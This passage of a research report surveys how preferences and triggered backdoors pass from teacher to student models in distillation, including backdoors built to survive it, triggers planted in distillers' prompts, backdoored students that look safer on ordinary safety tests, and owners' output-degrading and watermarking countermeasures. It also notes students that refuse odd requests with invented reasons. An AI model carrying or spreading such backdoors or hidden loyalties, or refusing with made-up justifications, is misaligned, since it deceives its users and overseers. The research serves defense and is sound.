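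The effect is still much weaker without a shared base model, and the medians understate the difference. The 35.3-point median covers nearly all students with the same Pythia model as their teacher. The 2.5-point median covers only the 14 percent of cross-architecture students that exceeded every control, so a typical cross-architecture student probably gained less.

Sharing an initialization also helps much less than sharing a base model. Two Pythia models with the same initial weights, trained on the same text in a different order, had a median of 6.0 points after pretraining had moved their weights apart. In OLMo, sharing the initialization did not help more than sharing the pretraining text. Models from two laboratories that train on similar web text might therefore have a little more in common than their separate random initializations suggest, but differences of one or two points are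 too small to support a firm conclusion.

These results come from a wide search over training settings, and the largest gains reflect the most favorable ones. When both initialization and data order differed, one Pythia student gained 61.1 points, but the median gain among exceedances was 0.8. Pythia's strongest results across models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language. Tang and colleagues also accepted some teachers whose loss on ordinary text had risen by up to 3 nats, a roughly 20-fold fall in the probability of the correct next token. No laboratory would distill a model that badly damaged. Training on numbers barely affected the OLMo students' language ability, so their gains of a few points are a better guide to ordinary practice.

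Feng and colleagues found a similar result with larger models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen2.5-7B teacher prompted to love cats. Depending on the LoRA settings, the Qwen student named cats as its favorite animal in 57 to 80 percent of answers, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent. Before training, the Llama model had not named cats in any of 1,000 answers. There was no control student trained on neutral numbers, so part of this small rise could come from number training in general. They ran each setting only once, but runs with 200,000 sequences and two repetitions showed the same gap. Schrodi and colleagues had also reported some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models.

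### Why one model's result does not predict another's

Swapping teacher and student can change how much passes, even when the two base models have the same size and architecture. Tang and colleagues explain this by separating a model's ability to transmit a preference from its ability to acquire one. They took 13 snapshots of a Pythia model from different points in its pretraining and trained a student from each on numbers from a teacher based on each. The transfer from snapshot i to snapshot j was close to a product:

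transfer(i → j) ≈ aᵢ · bⱼ

Here *a* measures how well a snapshot transmits traits, and *b* measures how well it acquires them. With a correction for how close the two snapshots are, *a* and *b* explained 95 to 98 percent of the variation in 13 such experiments, and 90 to 97 percent on combinations left out of the fit.

Suppose model X has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, while model Y has a = 0.4 and b = 0.8. These numbers are invented.

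| | Student based on X | Student based on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher based on X | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Teacher based on Y | 0.04 | 0.32 |

If researchers test X only as a teacher for students that share its base, they will find almost no transfer and may conclude that X is safe to distill. But Y would acquire a great deal from X. The formula describes snapshots of one model, so it is only a possible explanation for transfer between separately pretrained models, where a mismatch would reduce transfer further.

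This changes how to read the experiment by van der Weijden and colleagues, in which Ministral teachers hardly passed on their preferences to Ministral students through numbers. Ministral may transmit preferences poorly, acquire them poorly or both, and the experiment doesn't show which. A European government would need to know how well Ministral transmits them if it wanted to distill Ministral into a domestic model, and how well Ministral acquires them if it wanted to use Ministral as the student.

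### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The base model matters much less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues also tested this with on-policy distillation, again using teachers that had learned a preference for bears from invented documents. The students continued excerpts of ordinary text, and the researchers removed any that mentioned bears or used related words.

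Among small Pythia models, every student ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than its control had, whether or not it shared the teacher's initialization and data order. Students with the same base model as their teacher had no consistent advantage. In larger models and across families, the preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. The pairings included Pythia models of several sizes, Pythia with an OLMo model trained by the chip maker AMD, and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired more of the preference from the foreign teacher than from a teacher built on its own base, even though in 5 of those 13 the foreign teacher had the weaker preference of the two.

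Transfer still depended on which model was the teacher. Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. A small student is therefore not necessarily more likely than a large one to acquire its teacher's traits.

A teacher's preference may pass to a different model almost entirely through the probabilities the teacher gives to animal names it doesn't write. Much of the preference also passes this way between copies of one model. When Tang and colleagues left those names out of the loss, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

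These results suggest that a domestic base model protects a government less well in logit distillation than in text distillation. If a foreign open-weight teacher favors a party or a country, the student could learn that preference from the probabilities the teacher gives to the party's or country's name. Different vocabularies are a smaller obstacle than they would be with the standard logit loss, because Tang and colleagues limited the loss to tokens that both models' vocabularies encode in the same way. However, all their model pairs had compatible vocabularies, and they tested only simple preferences for animals, trees and colors.

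### Ordinary answers instead of numbers

A laboratory that distills Claude collects answers, code and explanations, which contain far more information than lists of numbers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preferences pass between different models through ordinary answers. The researchers prompted a teacher to favor a person, religion or country, had it answer everyday instructions, and removed answers that mentioned the target or visibly favored it. They then trained the students on the remaining text, most of which looked harmless.

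The table shows how often five students named the target when asked for their favorite president, religion, country or leader. The teacher was Google's Gemma-3-12B, and none of the students shared its base model.

| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 64% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% | – | – |
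| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% | – | – |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% | – | – |

Control students almost never named the targets, and the controls for Llama, Qwen and Gemma 4 never did. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma 4 students trained on 20,000 answers. The GPT students trained on a larger set based on 52,000 instructions, from which the researchers had randomly removed a tenth of the answers as a comparison for later tests. Each percentage comes from about 50 questions in one training run, so differences of ten points between students may mean little, but the difference between these students and their controls is much too large to be chance.

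A Llama student barely changed after training on a million number sequences from Qwen, but 20,000 ordinary answers from Gemma made another Llama student name Reagan in 74 percent of its answers. The experiments used different teachers and targets, so this is only a rough comparison. It still shows that having a different base model gives little assurance against hidden traits when the training data is ordinary language.

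The student from the teacher's own model family was not the most affected. Gemma 4, the successor to the teacher's base model, Gemma 3, acquired the weakest preference for Reagan. Its preference for Catholicism was about as strong as Llama's and three times as strong as Qwen's. A state could not have predicted these differences from the models' family names.

Results also varied by target. Draganov and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the teacher for 30 public figures and trained Gemma 3 students of three sizes on 10,000 answers each. The students came to favor many of the figures more, but by very different amounts. Figures a student already admired tended to gain more, although this pattern was unclear in the largest model, where the greatest share of figures gained. GPT-4.1 was poor at passing on a preference for Stalin. The researchers suggest that it may have refused to adopt the role,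 in which case the teacher's safety training would have limited what could pass to a student.

### How far the conditions resemble real distillation

In the main experiments, every training example came from the biased teacher. Draganov and colleagues also mixed in clean answers, using Catholicism as the target and Gemma 3 as the student. The strength of the preference depended on the affected answers' share of the data rather than their number. A mixture of 2,000 affected and 3,000 clean answers instilled the preference as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000. Feng and colleagues found that clean answers also weakened a preference for Reagan in Gemma-3-12B. When the affected share was small enough, the student behaved like the untrained model.

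This helps a laboratory that combines many sources. The American agencies allege that DeepSeek used twelve teachers, and a leaning in only one of them would affect only part of the data. That teacher's share of the data could still be high in the last stage of training. For example, a version of Japan's Llama 3.1 Swallow learned from a single foreign teacher, Gemma 2. This is similar to the experiment in which a Llama 3.1 student learned from Gemma 3, although Swallow's training data was in Japanese and nobody has reported a hidden preference in Gemma 2. Mixing several teachers would not dilute a leaning they share.

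Answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a story, also passed on more of the teacher's traits than answers to questions with few reasonable replies, such as arithmetic. A state that collects only solutions to mathematics problems therefore probably picks up less of a teacher's politics than one that builds a general assistant. This somewhat supports the earlier concern about the customer requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude, since many of them would be open-ended.

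Training all of a student's weights also reduced the effect. Feng and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on the published Catholicism data from Draganov and colleagues. With LoRA at ranks 2 and 8, the student named Catholicism in 53 and 54 percent of answers, compared with 14 percent when they trained all the weights. A laboratory with its own base model is likely to train all the weights, so the 14 percent figure may be closer to its situation. But the effect was mostly the same when the researchers chose the learning rate at which the student best predicted held-out text, unlike the owl and dog preferences in the number experiments.

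The experiments probably also exaggerate the risk because a system prompt told the teacher to favor the target in whatever it wrote, whereas an ordinary foreign model's leaning may affect only some topics. Draganov and colleagues were concerned with secret loyalties, but the figures above, like those for the Trump preference, measure only which favorites a student names.

### Whether this is still subliminal learning

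Ordinary answers can pass every filter and still be faintly related to the trait, in which case the learning is not strictly subliminal. In the United Kingdom data, a stricter AI judge flagged a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", the British term for trash bags. A model trained on enough such lists might learn to answer as someone British, even if it shared no weights with the teacher.

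Feng and colleagues found similar traces in the Catholicism data. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". Another AI judge, using the original instructions, rejected about half of a sample of these answers and 2 percent of the rest. At those rates, it would reject two or three answers with a listed word and about 20 without one in every 1,000. Some of the 20 may be false alarms, but the listed words were probably not the only clues. When the researchers used this judge to filter newly generated data, students named Catholicism about half as often, but the researchers trained only one student for each setting.

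According to Feng and colleagues, Conmy (2026) and Casademunt and colleagues (2026) attribute transfer across models to such faint clues. Draganov and colleagues offer the compatible explanation that models learn similar associations during pretraining, so one model can recognize wording that another associates with Reagan. This would explain why open-ended answers, which give the teacher more freedom in its wording, pass on more of the trait.

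It would also help explain why the Nemotron students didn't learn letter counting. They also trained on another model's answers to everyday instructions, but being good at counting letters doesn't typically change how a model phrases a recipe. Reagan's admirers have a recognizable vocabulary that appears throughout the web text on which all large models train. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but if it is right, political leanings should transfer between base models more easily than hidden skills.

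Draganov and colleagues also used a steering vector to make Gemma-3-4B favor a target, and left its openly favorable answers in the data. In most cases, students based on Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2 named the target or something closely related in fewer than 20 percent of answers, less often than students of the prompted teachers did. The researchers call this result confusing. If visible meaning were all that mattered, open praise should have worked better than faint hints. The steered answers may have differed from the prompted ones in other ways, but the experiment doesn't rule out a signal that neither people nor AI judges have identified. Attempts to remove such a signal by filtering and paraphrasing are discussed later.

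Feng and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues (2026) also found that influence reaches a different model less readily through numbers than through natural language. Aden-Ali and colleagues passed preferences between model families with logit-linear selection, in which the teacher only scores existing text. This makes it more plausible that Claude's leanings could reach a DeepSeek model through grades. But Aden-Ali and colleagues selected examples to convey a preference, whereas DeepSeek would have wanted grades that reflected the quality of the answers.

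## Whether triggered backdoors survive distillation

A preference for Reagan or Catholicism can affect anything a teacher model writes, but a backdoor shows only when its trigger appears, and the text a distiller collects may never include the trigger. Suppose a trigger phrase occurs in one of every million ordinary prompts. A dataset of 800,000 examples, about the size DeepSeek used to distill R1, would contain the phrase 0.8 times on average and would have a 45 percent chance of not containing it at all. A common topic used as a trigger would come up far more often, but the distiller's staff could then read the teacher's strange answers.

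The evidence that a set of prompts can give about a backdoor is

I = Σₓ KL( b(· | x) ‖ c(· | x) )

where x runs over the prompts, b is the backdoored teacher's distribution over replies, c is the distribution of the same teacher without the backdoor, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first section. If b and c are identical for every prompt in the set, I is zero, and no student can learn the backdoor from that data, whether it sees text or probabilities. A backdoor can pass without its trigger only if the teacher also differs slightly from a clean one on ordinary prompts. Real backdoors tend to have such side effects, because training a model to react to one phrase changes weights that it uses for everything else. As with the invented teacher's leaning toward Riga, probabilities expose such small differences far more directly than text does.

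### Early work on classifiers

Researchers first studied distillation as a way to remove backdoors. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which ordinary backdoors did not survive distillation, then presents one designed to survive it. The researchers' models classified text, for example as positive or negative reviews, and the trigger made a model choose the attacker's category. They report over 80 percent transfer to student models that learned from the teacher's probabilities on clean data.

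That attack assumed the attacker knew which dataset the distiller would use. It also targeted a classifier, which chooses among a few labels, so a small push toward one label can change its answer. Because a chatbot has to produce a whole reply, it is unclear whether the result applies to the models that states want to distill.

### A skill and a backdoor through the same four channels

Mansurov and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a backdoor and another hidden trait. Their teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and the version of Gemma 4 with roughly four billion parameters. They distilled each teacher into two students, one with the same base model as the teacher and a smaller one from the same family. The students learned from 3,000 number lists or 3,000 answers to everyday questions, using either the text or the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely tokens.

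The experiments covered the ARC-Challenge skill and the refusal backdoor from the first section, as well as GPQA, a harder science exam. They used four different triggers for the backdoor. The table gives averages over the four students, in percent.

| Measure | Before training | Text, number lists | Text, everyday answers | Probabilities, number lists | Probabilities, everyday answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
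| GPQA, correct answers | 26.3 | 29.4 | 31.1 | 28.2 | 31.1 |
| ARC-Challenge, correct answers | 72.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.2 |
| Triggered requests refused, best trigger | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 57.5 |
| Triggered requests refused, all four triggers | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 9.9 | 31.0 |

Exam knowledge passed about as well through text as through probabilities, but the backdoor did not pass through text. No student trained on text, even one with the same base model as its teacher, refused more than 5.5 percent of triggered requests, and one of the untrained models had refused 6.0 percent.

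The evidence on exam knowledge is weaker for number lists than for everyday answers. On GPQA, a control student trained on a clean teacher's number lists gained 2.0 points and the exam teacher's student gained 3.5, a difference of three questions out of 198. With everyday answers, the control gained nothing and the exam teacher's student gained 5.1 points.

The 57.5 percent figure is for the trigger that transferred best, which was modeled on the design by De Muri and colleagues. The other three triggers averaged 22 percent under the same conditions. A state that distills an open-weight model by training on its output probabilities could therefore acquire part of a backdoor, even if the backdoor's maker never considered distillation.

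The teachers showed the kind of side effect that makes this possible. Without a trigger, they refused only about 2 to 6 percent of requests, but the Qwen teachers still gave the tokens of their fixed refusal sentence a geometric mean probability of about 76 percent. The original model, for which the trigger had no special meaning, gave them 0.7 percent on prompts that contained it. Training on ordinary answers would expose a student to only part of this change, mainly a higher probability of opening with an apology. Most of the teacher's answers contained no apology, so a student trained only on the text had little to learn from.

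### What the students may have learned instead

When Mansurov and colleagues counted only replies that contained the teacher's exact refusal sentence, every student of a backdoored teacher scored 0 percent. The figures in the table come from an AI judge that also recognized other refusals. The judge agreed with human labels in 98 percent of 50 sampled cases, so its errors are unlikely to explain the large differences.

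Many of the refusals came with an invented reason. One student declined to write a database query because the trigger word was not valid in the query language, and another mistook a five-digit trigger for a mistyped year. These students may have learned to refuse requests that contain anything odd, rather than to react to one particular string. Mansurov and colleagues didn't test other odd strings. They also compared the backdoor students only with untrained models, not with control students that had learned from a clean teacher's probabilities. Most of their results rest on a single training run.

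A tendency to refuse odd input would be much less useful to an attacker than a secret password, and ordinary users would soon run into it. But it would be easy to mistake for caution if the model gave plausible reasons for refusing.

### Backdoors designed to survive

Mansurov and colleagues cite De Muri and colleagues as having shown that ordinary backdoors fail to pass through sequence distillation. But De Muri and colleagues studied logit distillation, and the six existing backdoors they tested still stayed below 6 percent in the students. That result is in some tension with Mansurov and colleagues' later experiment, where ordinary triggers reached 22 percent.

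Two differences may explain the gap. First, five of the six older backdoors worked in only 10 to 37 percent of cases in the teachers, whereas Mansurov and colleagues' teacher models refused almost every triggered request. Weakness can't be the whole explanation, because the sixth older backdoor worked in 93 percent of cases in its teacher and 2 percent in the student. Second, the older backdoors made a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests, which goes against its training, while every chat model already refuses some requests.

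De Muri and colleagues then built backdoors for an attacker who expects distillation and can guess what kind of public prompts the distiller will use. These backdoors affected the teacher's behavior on ordinary prompts enough for the student to learn from, but too little to show in the teacher's text. When Llama 3.1 8B taught Llama 3.2 3B, the students complied with up to about 60 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. On Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions, the figure was 24 percent.

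The attacker did not need to guess the exact prompts, because the backdoors usually passed, though often less strongly, when the distiller used a different public collection of prompts. Training all the student's weights instead of using LoRA gave no protection. On Alpaca, the two methods passed on the backdoor about equally well at a low learning rate, but at higher rates training all the weights passed on about twice as much. Preferences in number lists, by contrast, passed more easily with LoRA.

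De Muri and colleagues also tried a backdoor that made the model reply in French, and repeated both attacks on other models. Each cell in the next table gives the student's rate with the trigger, then without it. All students learned from probabilities.

| Teacher and student | Complies with harmful requests | Replies in French |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% / 45.3% | 49.7% / 1.7% |
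| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% / 5.1% | 62.8% / 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% / 21.1% | 68.6% / 3.3% |

The last row matters most to a laboratory with its own base model, because Llama 2 and Mistral come from different companies. The French backdoor passed between them as strongly as between two copies of Llama 2. The backdoor for harmful requests did not pass, since the Mistral student complied just as often without the trigger. That student had lost some of its safety training. The Qwen student had too, but the trigger still changed how often it complied.

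In Llama 3, the backdoor had the opposite effect on untriggered requests. A student distilled on Alpaca from a clean teacher complied with 10 percent of harmful requests, while the backdoored teacher's student complied with 1.9 percent when the trigger was absent. This is probably because the researchers had trained the backdoored teacher to refuse such requests without the trigger. A government that compared the two students on an ordinary safety test would have chosen the one with the backdoor.

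### A backdoor through number lists

The French replies in that experiment came from students trained on ordinary instructions. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a similar backdoor could pass through number lists. They trained a teacher built on Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The students had the same base model, and their training data contained no names, questions or French.

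Three students learned from their teachers' probabilities on about 90,000 number lists. On average, the students answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5 percent for the teachers. The students never did so for prompts with men's names or no name. They also answered in French for 20.2 percent of prompts with women's names that the teachers had not seen in training, so they had learned a rule about a category of names. This makes the result harder to dismiss as a general reaction to odd input.

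It also shows that a trait can pass between models that share a base model even when the training data contains no related text. In terms of the formula above, training the teacher on names had slightly changed how it continued lists of numbers.

But the effect was fragile. The three students reached 15.0, 16.8 and 38.8 percent when the researchers limited LoRA to the attention layers in both teacher and student. When they applied LoRA of the same rank to all the layers it normally covers, the rate never exceeded 1 percent. They had also kept only the half of the number lists that were most typical of the teacher compared with its base model, which a distiller would have no reason to do.

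Training on text alone also transferred the backdoor, but it took far more data. One student trained on 4.5 million number lists and first answered in French after about 3.4 million. Its rate of French replies to the trigger peaked at 17.0 percent and ended at 8.5 percent, again with no French replies to other prompts. This student had different LoRA settings and a different kind of teacher, which the researchers controlled with a steering vector, so the fiftyfold difference in data is only a rough measure of what the probabilities contribute.

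Several of the alleged campaigns against Claude involved more than 3.4 million exchanges, so the amount of text is attainable. But other companies built the student models in those campaigns, and none of these experiments passed a backdoor through number lists from one company's model to another's.

### When the distiller's prompts contain the trigger

In the experiments so far, the full trigger was absent from the distiller's prompts or rare in them. The difference between distilling from text and distilling from probabilities becomes much smaller when an attacker can slip the trigger into some of those prompts. This could happen if the publisher of a model also supplies prompts for distilling it, or if the distiller gathers prompts from public websites.

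Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a team largely from Alibaba, put the trigger into 2 percent of the prompts and compared four methods in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*. The teacher and student were both built on Llama-3.2-3B, and the backdoor made the model answer harmful requests.

| Method | What the student learned from | Harmful answers with the trigger | Without the trigger |
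|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence distillation | Teacher's text | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Standard logit distillation | Teacher's probabilities on its own text | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Logit distillation with the on-policy loss | Teacher's probabilities on its own text | 53.3% | 16.7% |
| On-policy distillation | Teacher's probabilities on the student's text | 89.2% | 15.8% |

Training on the teacher's text transferred the backdoor about as well as training on its probabilities here, since the differences among the first three methods are no larger than the variation between training runs. When the trigger is in the prompt, the teacher writes out the harmful behavior, and the student can copy it like any other answer. The distiller's staff could find those answers by reading the data, since about one prompt in fifty would produce one.

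On-policy distillation removes even that chance, because the student writes the training text. Fu and colleagues also discarded every harmful answer that the student wrote during training, and the backdoor still passed to the student. Blending the teacher's scores for each triggered prompt with its scores for the same prompt without the trigger stopped the transfer, so the difference between the scores must have carried the backdoor. Across four pairs of models, the largest of which was Qwen3-32B teaching Qwen3-8B, triggers in only 0.5 percent of prompts produced the harmful behavior in 32 to 72 percent of triggered cases.

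Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, report a similar result for teachers meant to make a student safer. With the trigger in as few as 3 percent of prompts, the backdoor worked in up to 70 percent of cases. In most settings, the backdoor appeared sooner when the student matched the teacher's probabilities for several likely tokens than when the student was scored only on the token it had written. As Song and Zheng note, these students also became better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. Song and Zheng add that the attack needs both a compromised teacher and tampered prompts, and that the result doesn't show that backdoors arise under clean supervision.

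### How much the teacher contributes

If the training data contains triggered prompts, a student might learn the backdoor from those examples alone. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested for this by training some students without a teacher. They used 3,000 everyday prompts, 150 of which contained a rare string that made the teacher refuse. The students came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and were smaller than the teachers. Those without a teacher trained on human-written answers, with refusals added for the 150 triggered prompts.

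In the setting where the backdoor transferred best, the Qwen student refused about 10 percent of triggered requests when trained without a teacher, 62 percent when trained on the teacher's text, and 95 percent when also trained on the teacher's probabilities. The teacher's text and the data used without a teacher contained the same 150 refusals, so the increase from 10 to 62 percent came from the other 2,850 answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student can imitate another model's style more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few odd examples.

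Even without the teacher, the Llama and Gemma students trained on the 150 examples refused 87 to 93 percent of triggered requests. A state that checks its foreign teacher carefully but takes ready-made question-and-answer pairs from an untrusted source could therefore end up with the same backdoor in its own model.

Sumit and colleagues also tested six other strings that looked like the trigger. The Qwen student that refused 95 percent of triggered requests also refused 44 percent of requests containing one of these strings, and its teacher refused 99 percent of them. This supports the suspicion that some of Mansurov and colleagues' student models had learned to refuse odd input in general.

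Students trained without triggered prompts acquired no measurable backdoor in any of the three families, even when they learned from the teacher's probabilities. The apparent conflict with Mansurov and colleagues may arise because the two groups measured similar students differently. Sumit and colleagues counted only replies that began with the teacher's exact refusal, and by a similarly strict standard Mansurov and colleagues would also have reported zero. The training methods also differed, because only half of the loss in the later experiment came from the teacher's probabilities.

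### Text-only access and open weights

A state that writes its own prompts and collects only text runs little risk of importing a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase. This protection doesn't depend on using a different base model, since student models in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments that shared their teacher's base also failed to learn the backdoor from text. Political preferences, by contrast, passed easily through ordinary answers even between different base models.

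The protection depends on who supplies the prompts. If Moonshot trained on Claude's replies to the customer requests it allegedly forwarded, anyone with a Moonshot account could have added text to the training prompts. An attacker would still need a teacher that reacts to the trigger, and nobody has alleged that Claude has a backdoor. The attack may require few prompts. In experiments by Sumit and colleagues, the backdoor transferred to the Qwen student with 150 triggered prompts but not with 60. They cite earlier research that found the number of such examples matters more than their share of the data. If that also holds for distillation, collecting more clean text would not dilute the backdoor.

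Open weights give the distiller more information, but they also give an attacker more ways to pass on a backdoor. The distiller can use the teacher's probabilities, which produced nearly all the backdoor transfer when prompts lacked the trigger, or on-policy distillation, which produced the strongest transfer when prompts included it. The model's publisher can also expect distillation and prepare for it. A cautious state could download an open-weight teacher and train only on its text, as K2 Think's developers did. This is less efficient than logit distillation, though exam knowledge transferred about as well either way.

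None of this helps a developer who also starts from foreign weights, since those may already contain a backdoor.

The largest teacher in these experiments has 32 billion parameters and the largest student nine billion, far fewer than frontier models. Larger students might distinguish a trigger from similar strings more precisely or learn it from fewer examples. The evidence for transfer between chat models from different companies comes from one pair, Llama 2 and Mistral, and from students trained on the teacher's probabilities. No experiment tested whether a backdoor passes through text between different companies' models when some prompts contain the trigger, which is the case that would matter for Chinese firms distilling Claude. Sumit and colleagues' Qwen student learned its backdoor from text even though its base model differed from its teacher's, so a different base model would probably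 offer little protection in that case either.

Nearly all the triggers were also specific words, numbers or phrases. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger built is instead triggered by a user's political views, and a general assistant's training prompts might include users who hold those views. The teacher would then show its loyalty in the collected text, where a student could learn it and a careful reader could notice it.

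The students in these experiments learned from short answers or lists of numbers, not the reasoning traces that distillers of frontier models most want. A backdoored reasoning model might write out steps that hint at its trigger even when the trigger is absent, which would give a student more to learn from and an inspector more to find. Or its reasoning might look normal in every case. K2 Think was trained on long worked solutions from a teacher with the same base model, and nobody has tested a backdoor under those conditions.

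## What the teacher's owner can do to its outputs

The owner of a closed model supplies every answer a distiller collects and can change those answers once it suspects distillation. In their September advisory accusing six Chinese firms, the NSA, CISA and FBI call on American companies to make "targeted response changes", subtle alterations that make distillation less worthwhile. An owner could also mark its answers so that it can later prove copying, or use them to give the student model a behavior it chooses.

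### The agencies' recommendation

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists ways companies can alter their models' outputs. They can vary their answers to suspected distillers, limit the depth of the reasoning, reach correct answers by different paths, and write in an inconsistent style. They can also send a suspected distiller's requests to a weaker model without disclosing it.

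It is unclear how certain a company should be before it degrades a model's answers. The agencies' summary covers "suspected" attempts, but *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the measure as being for requests judged malicious with high confidence. SecureWorld explains that the downgrade is kept secret because a distiller who knew about it could find a way around it. The agencies do want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes.

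Secretly switching models would also change what a student can inherit. A laboratory that thinks it is distilling a company's best model would receive a weaker model's answers and leanings. The two models may have similar leanings because the same company trained them. But testing the model it had paid for would no longer tell the laboratory what its student had been exposed to. The other alterations, such as shallower reasoning, mainly affect skills rather than leanings.

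The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs and makes them somewhat less accurate. Noise does little to hide a leaning from someone who collects many answers. The invented teacher from the first section names Riga in 8 percent of its answers, compared with 5 percent for a neutral one. If the owner replaced one answer in ten with a random choice among the four cities, the figures would be 9.7 and 7.0 percent. Someone counting answers would then need about 360 of them to notice the gap, up from about 210. A distiller with millions of answers would still detect it, and honest customers would get a random answer one time in ten.

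According to the agencies, Chinese firms run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. An alteration therefore has to make the student model worse without being obvious enough for those checks to catch.

### Making the student worse

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, developed the best-known method for spoiling a teacher's text. It changes which tokens the teacher writes, so that the text stays plausible but is bad to learn from. The owner doesn't know the distiller's model, so it uses a stand-in, called the proxy:

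1. The owner measures the proxy's loss on a task, such as solving math problems, and computes the direction g in which a change to the proxy's parameters θ would raise that loss fastest.
2. It makes a second copy of the proxy and moves the parameters a small distance ε in that direction. The copy is now slightly worse at the task.
3. At each position, it compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token x.
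4. It raises the teacher's scores for tokens that the worse copy favors, and then samples the next token.

The comparison in step 3 is

h(x) = [ log p(x | context; θ + εg) − log p(x | context; θ) ] / ε

To a first approximation, h(x) is how fast the proxy's loss on the task would rise if the proxy trained on token x. The teacher then samples in proportion to

exp[ log q(x | context) / τ + λ · h(x) ]

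where q is the teacher's usual distribution, τ is the temperature, a setting for how random the sampling is, and λ is the strength of the alteration. In this invented example, τ is 1 and λ is 0.5:

| Next token | Usual probability | h | Altered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 58% | −1 | 30% |
| "then" | 40% | +1 | 57% |
| A word in another language | 2% | +4 | 13% |

Swapping "so" for "then" doesn't make the text worse for a reader. But the method also makes the foreign word more than six times as likely, because the worse copy favors it so strongly.

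Savani and colleagues tested the method on a teacher that DeepSeek had made by distilling R1 into a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student, Llama-3.2-3B, trained only on the teacher's text. The teacher could still solve 70 percent of the problems while producing text that left the student worse at math than before distillation. When the researchers raised the temperature instead, the teacher's text harmed the student as much only once the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 percent. The proxy and the student came from different companies, so an owner may not need to know the distiller's base model.

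Honest users would still notice the change. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that lowering the teacher's accuracy by about 20 percent lowered the student's by about 40 percent, and that the altered text often contained irrelevant tokens at the start of the reasoning and between paragraphs. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives an example in which the teacher switches languages while solving a math problem posed in English. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) gives another in which the text starts out acceptably and then keeps repeating one random character, which a distiller's quality check should easily catch.

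Both these papers propose subtler methods. The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* alters only sentences where the reasoning branches or turns back. Altering random sentences instead did much less damage with the same teacher and student models that Savani and colleagues used. Much of what a student learns from a reasoning trace may therefore come from a small part of it.

Even an alteration that passes the quality checks may not do lasting damage. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers had tested such defenses only right after distillation, though developers often follow it with reinforcement learning. They used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent. They built the students on Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained them on text from a teacher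 built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model of the same family.

After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings did almost as well as one trained on unaltered text. They also did better than a model trained only with reinforcement learning, so the altered text still helped. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, which the researchers attribute to how bad the teacher had become. They think even a 10 percent loss of accuracy would probably be too much for a commercial service. The students in this test were tiny and antidistillation sampling is an early method, so a subtler method might work better against a larger model.

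An owner that alters answers only for suspected distillers could accept a bigger loss of accuracy, because most customers would never see it. But bigger losses are easier for a distiller to notice, especially one that sends the same questions through several accounts and compares the answers.

### Marking the student

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text that its owner can recognize later. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half at each position, and the software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Readers usually notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If G of T tokens are green, the test statistic is

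z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A student trained on watermarked text may learn to favor the same green tokens. If 5,200 of the 10,000 tokens in its answers are green, z is 4, which would happen by chance about three times in 100,000. A watermark that survives training is a hidden trait that the teacher's owner planted on purpose, but it is harmless to the student's users.

Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta reported in 2024 that such marks can survive. In experiments with Llama models that learned from text, they could detect training on watermarked text with high confidence even when it made up only 5 percent of the training text, provided they had the student's weights. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their main models, which would make the test easier. Watermarking also need not make answers much worse for honest users. When Google tested its own watermark on nearly 20 million answers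 from its Gemini models, users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally.

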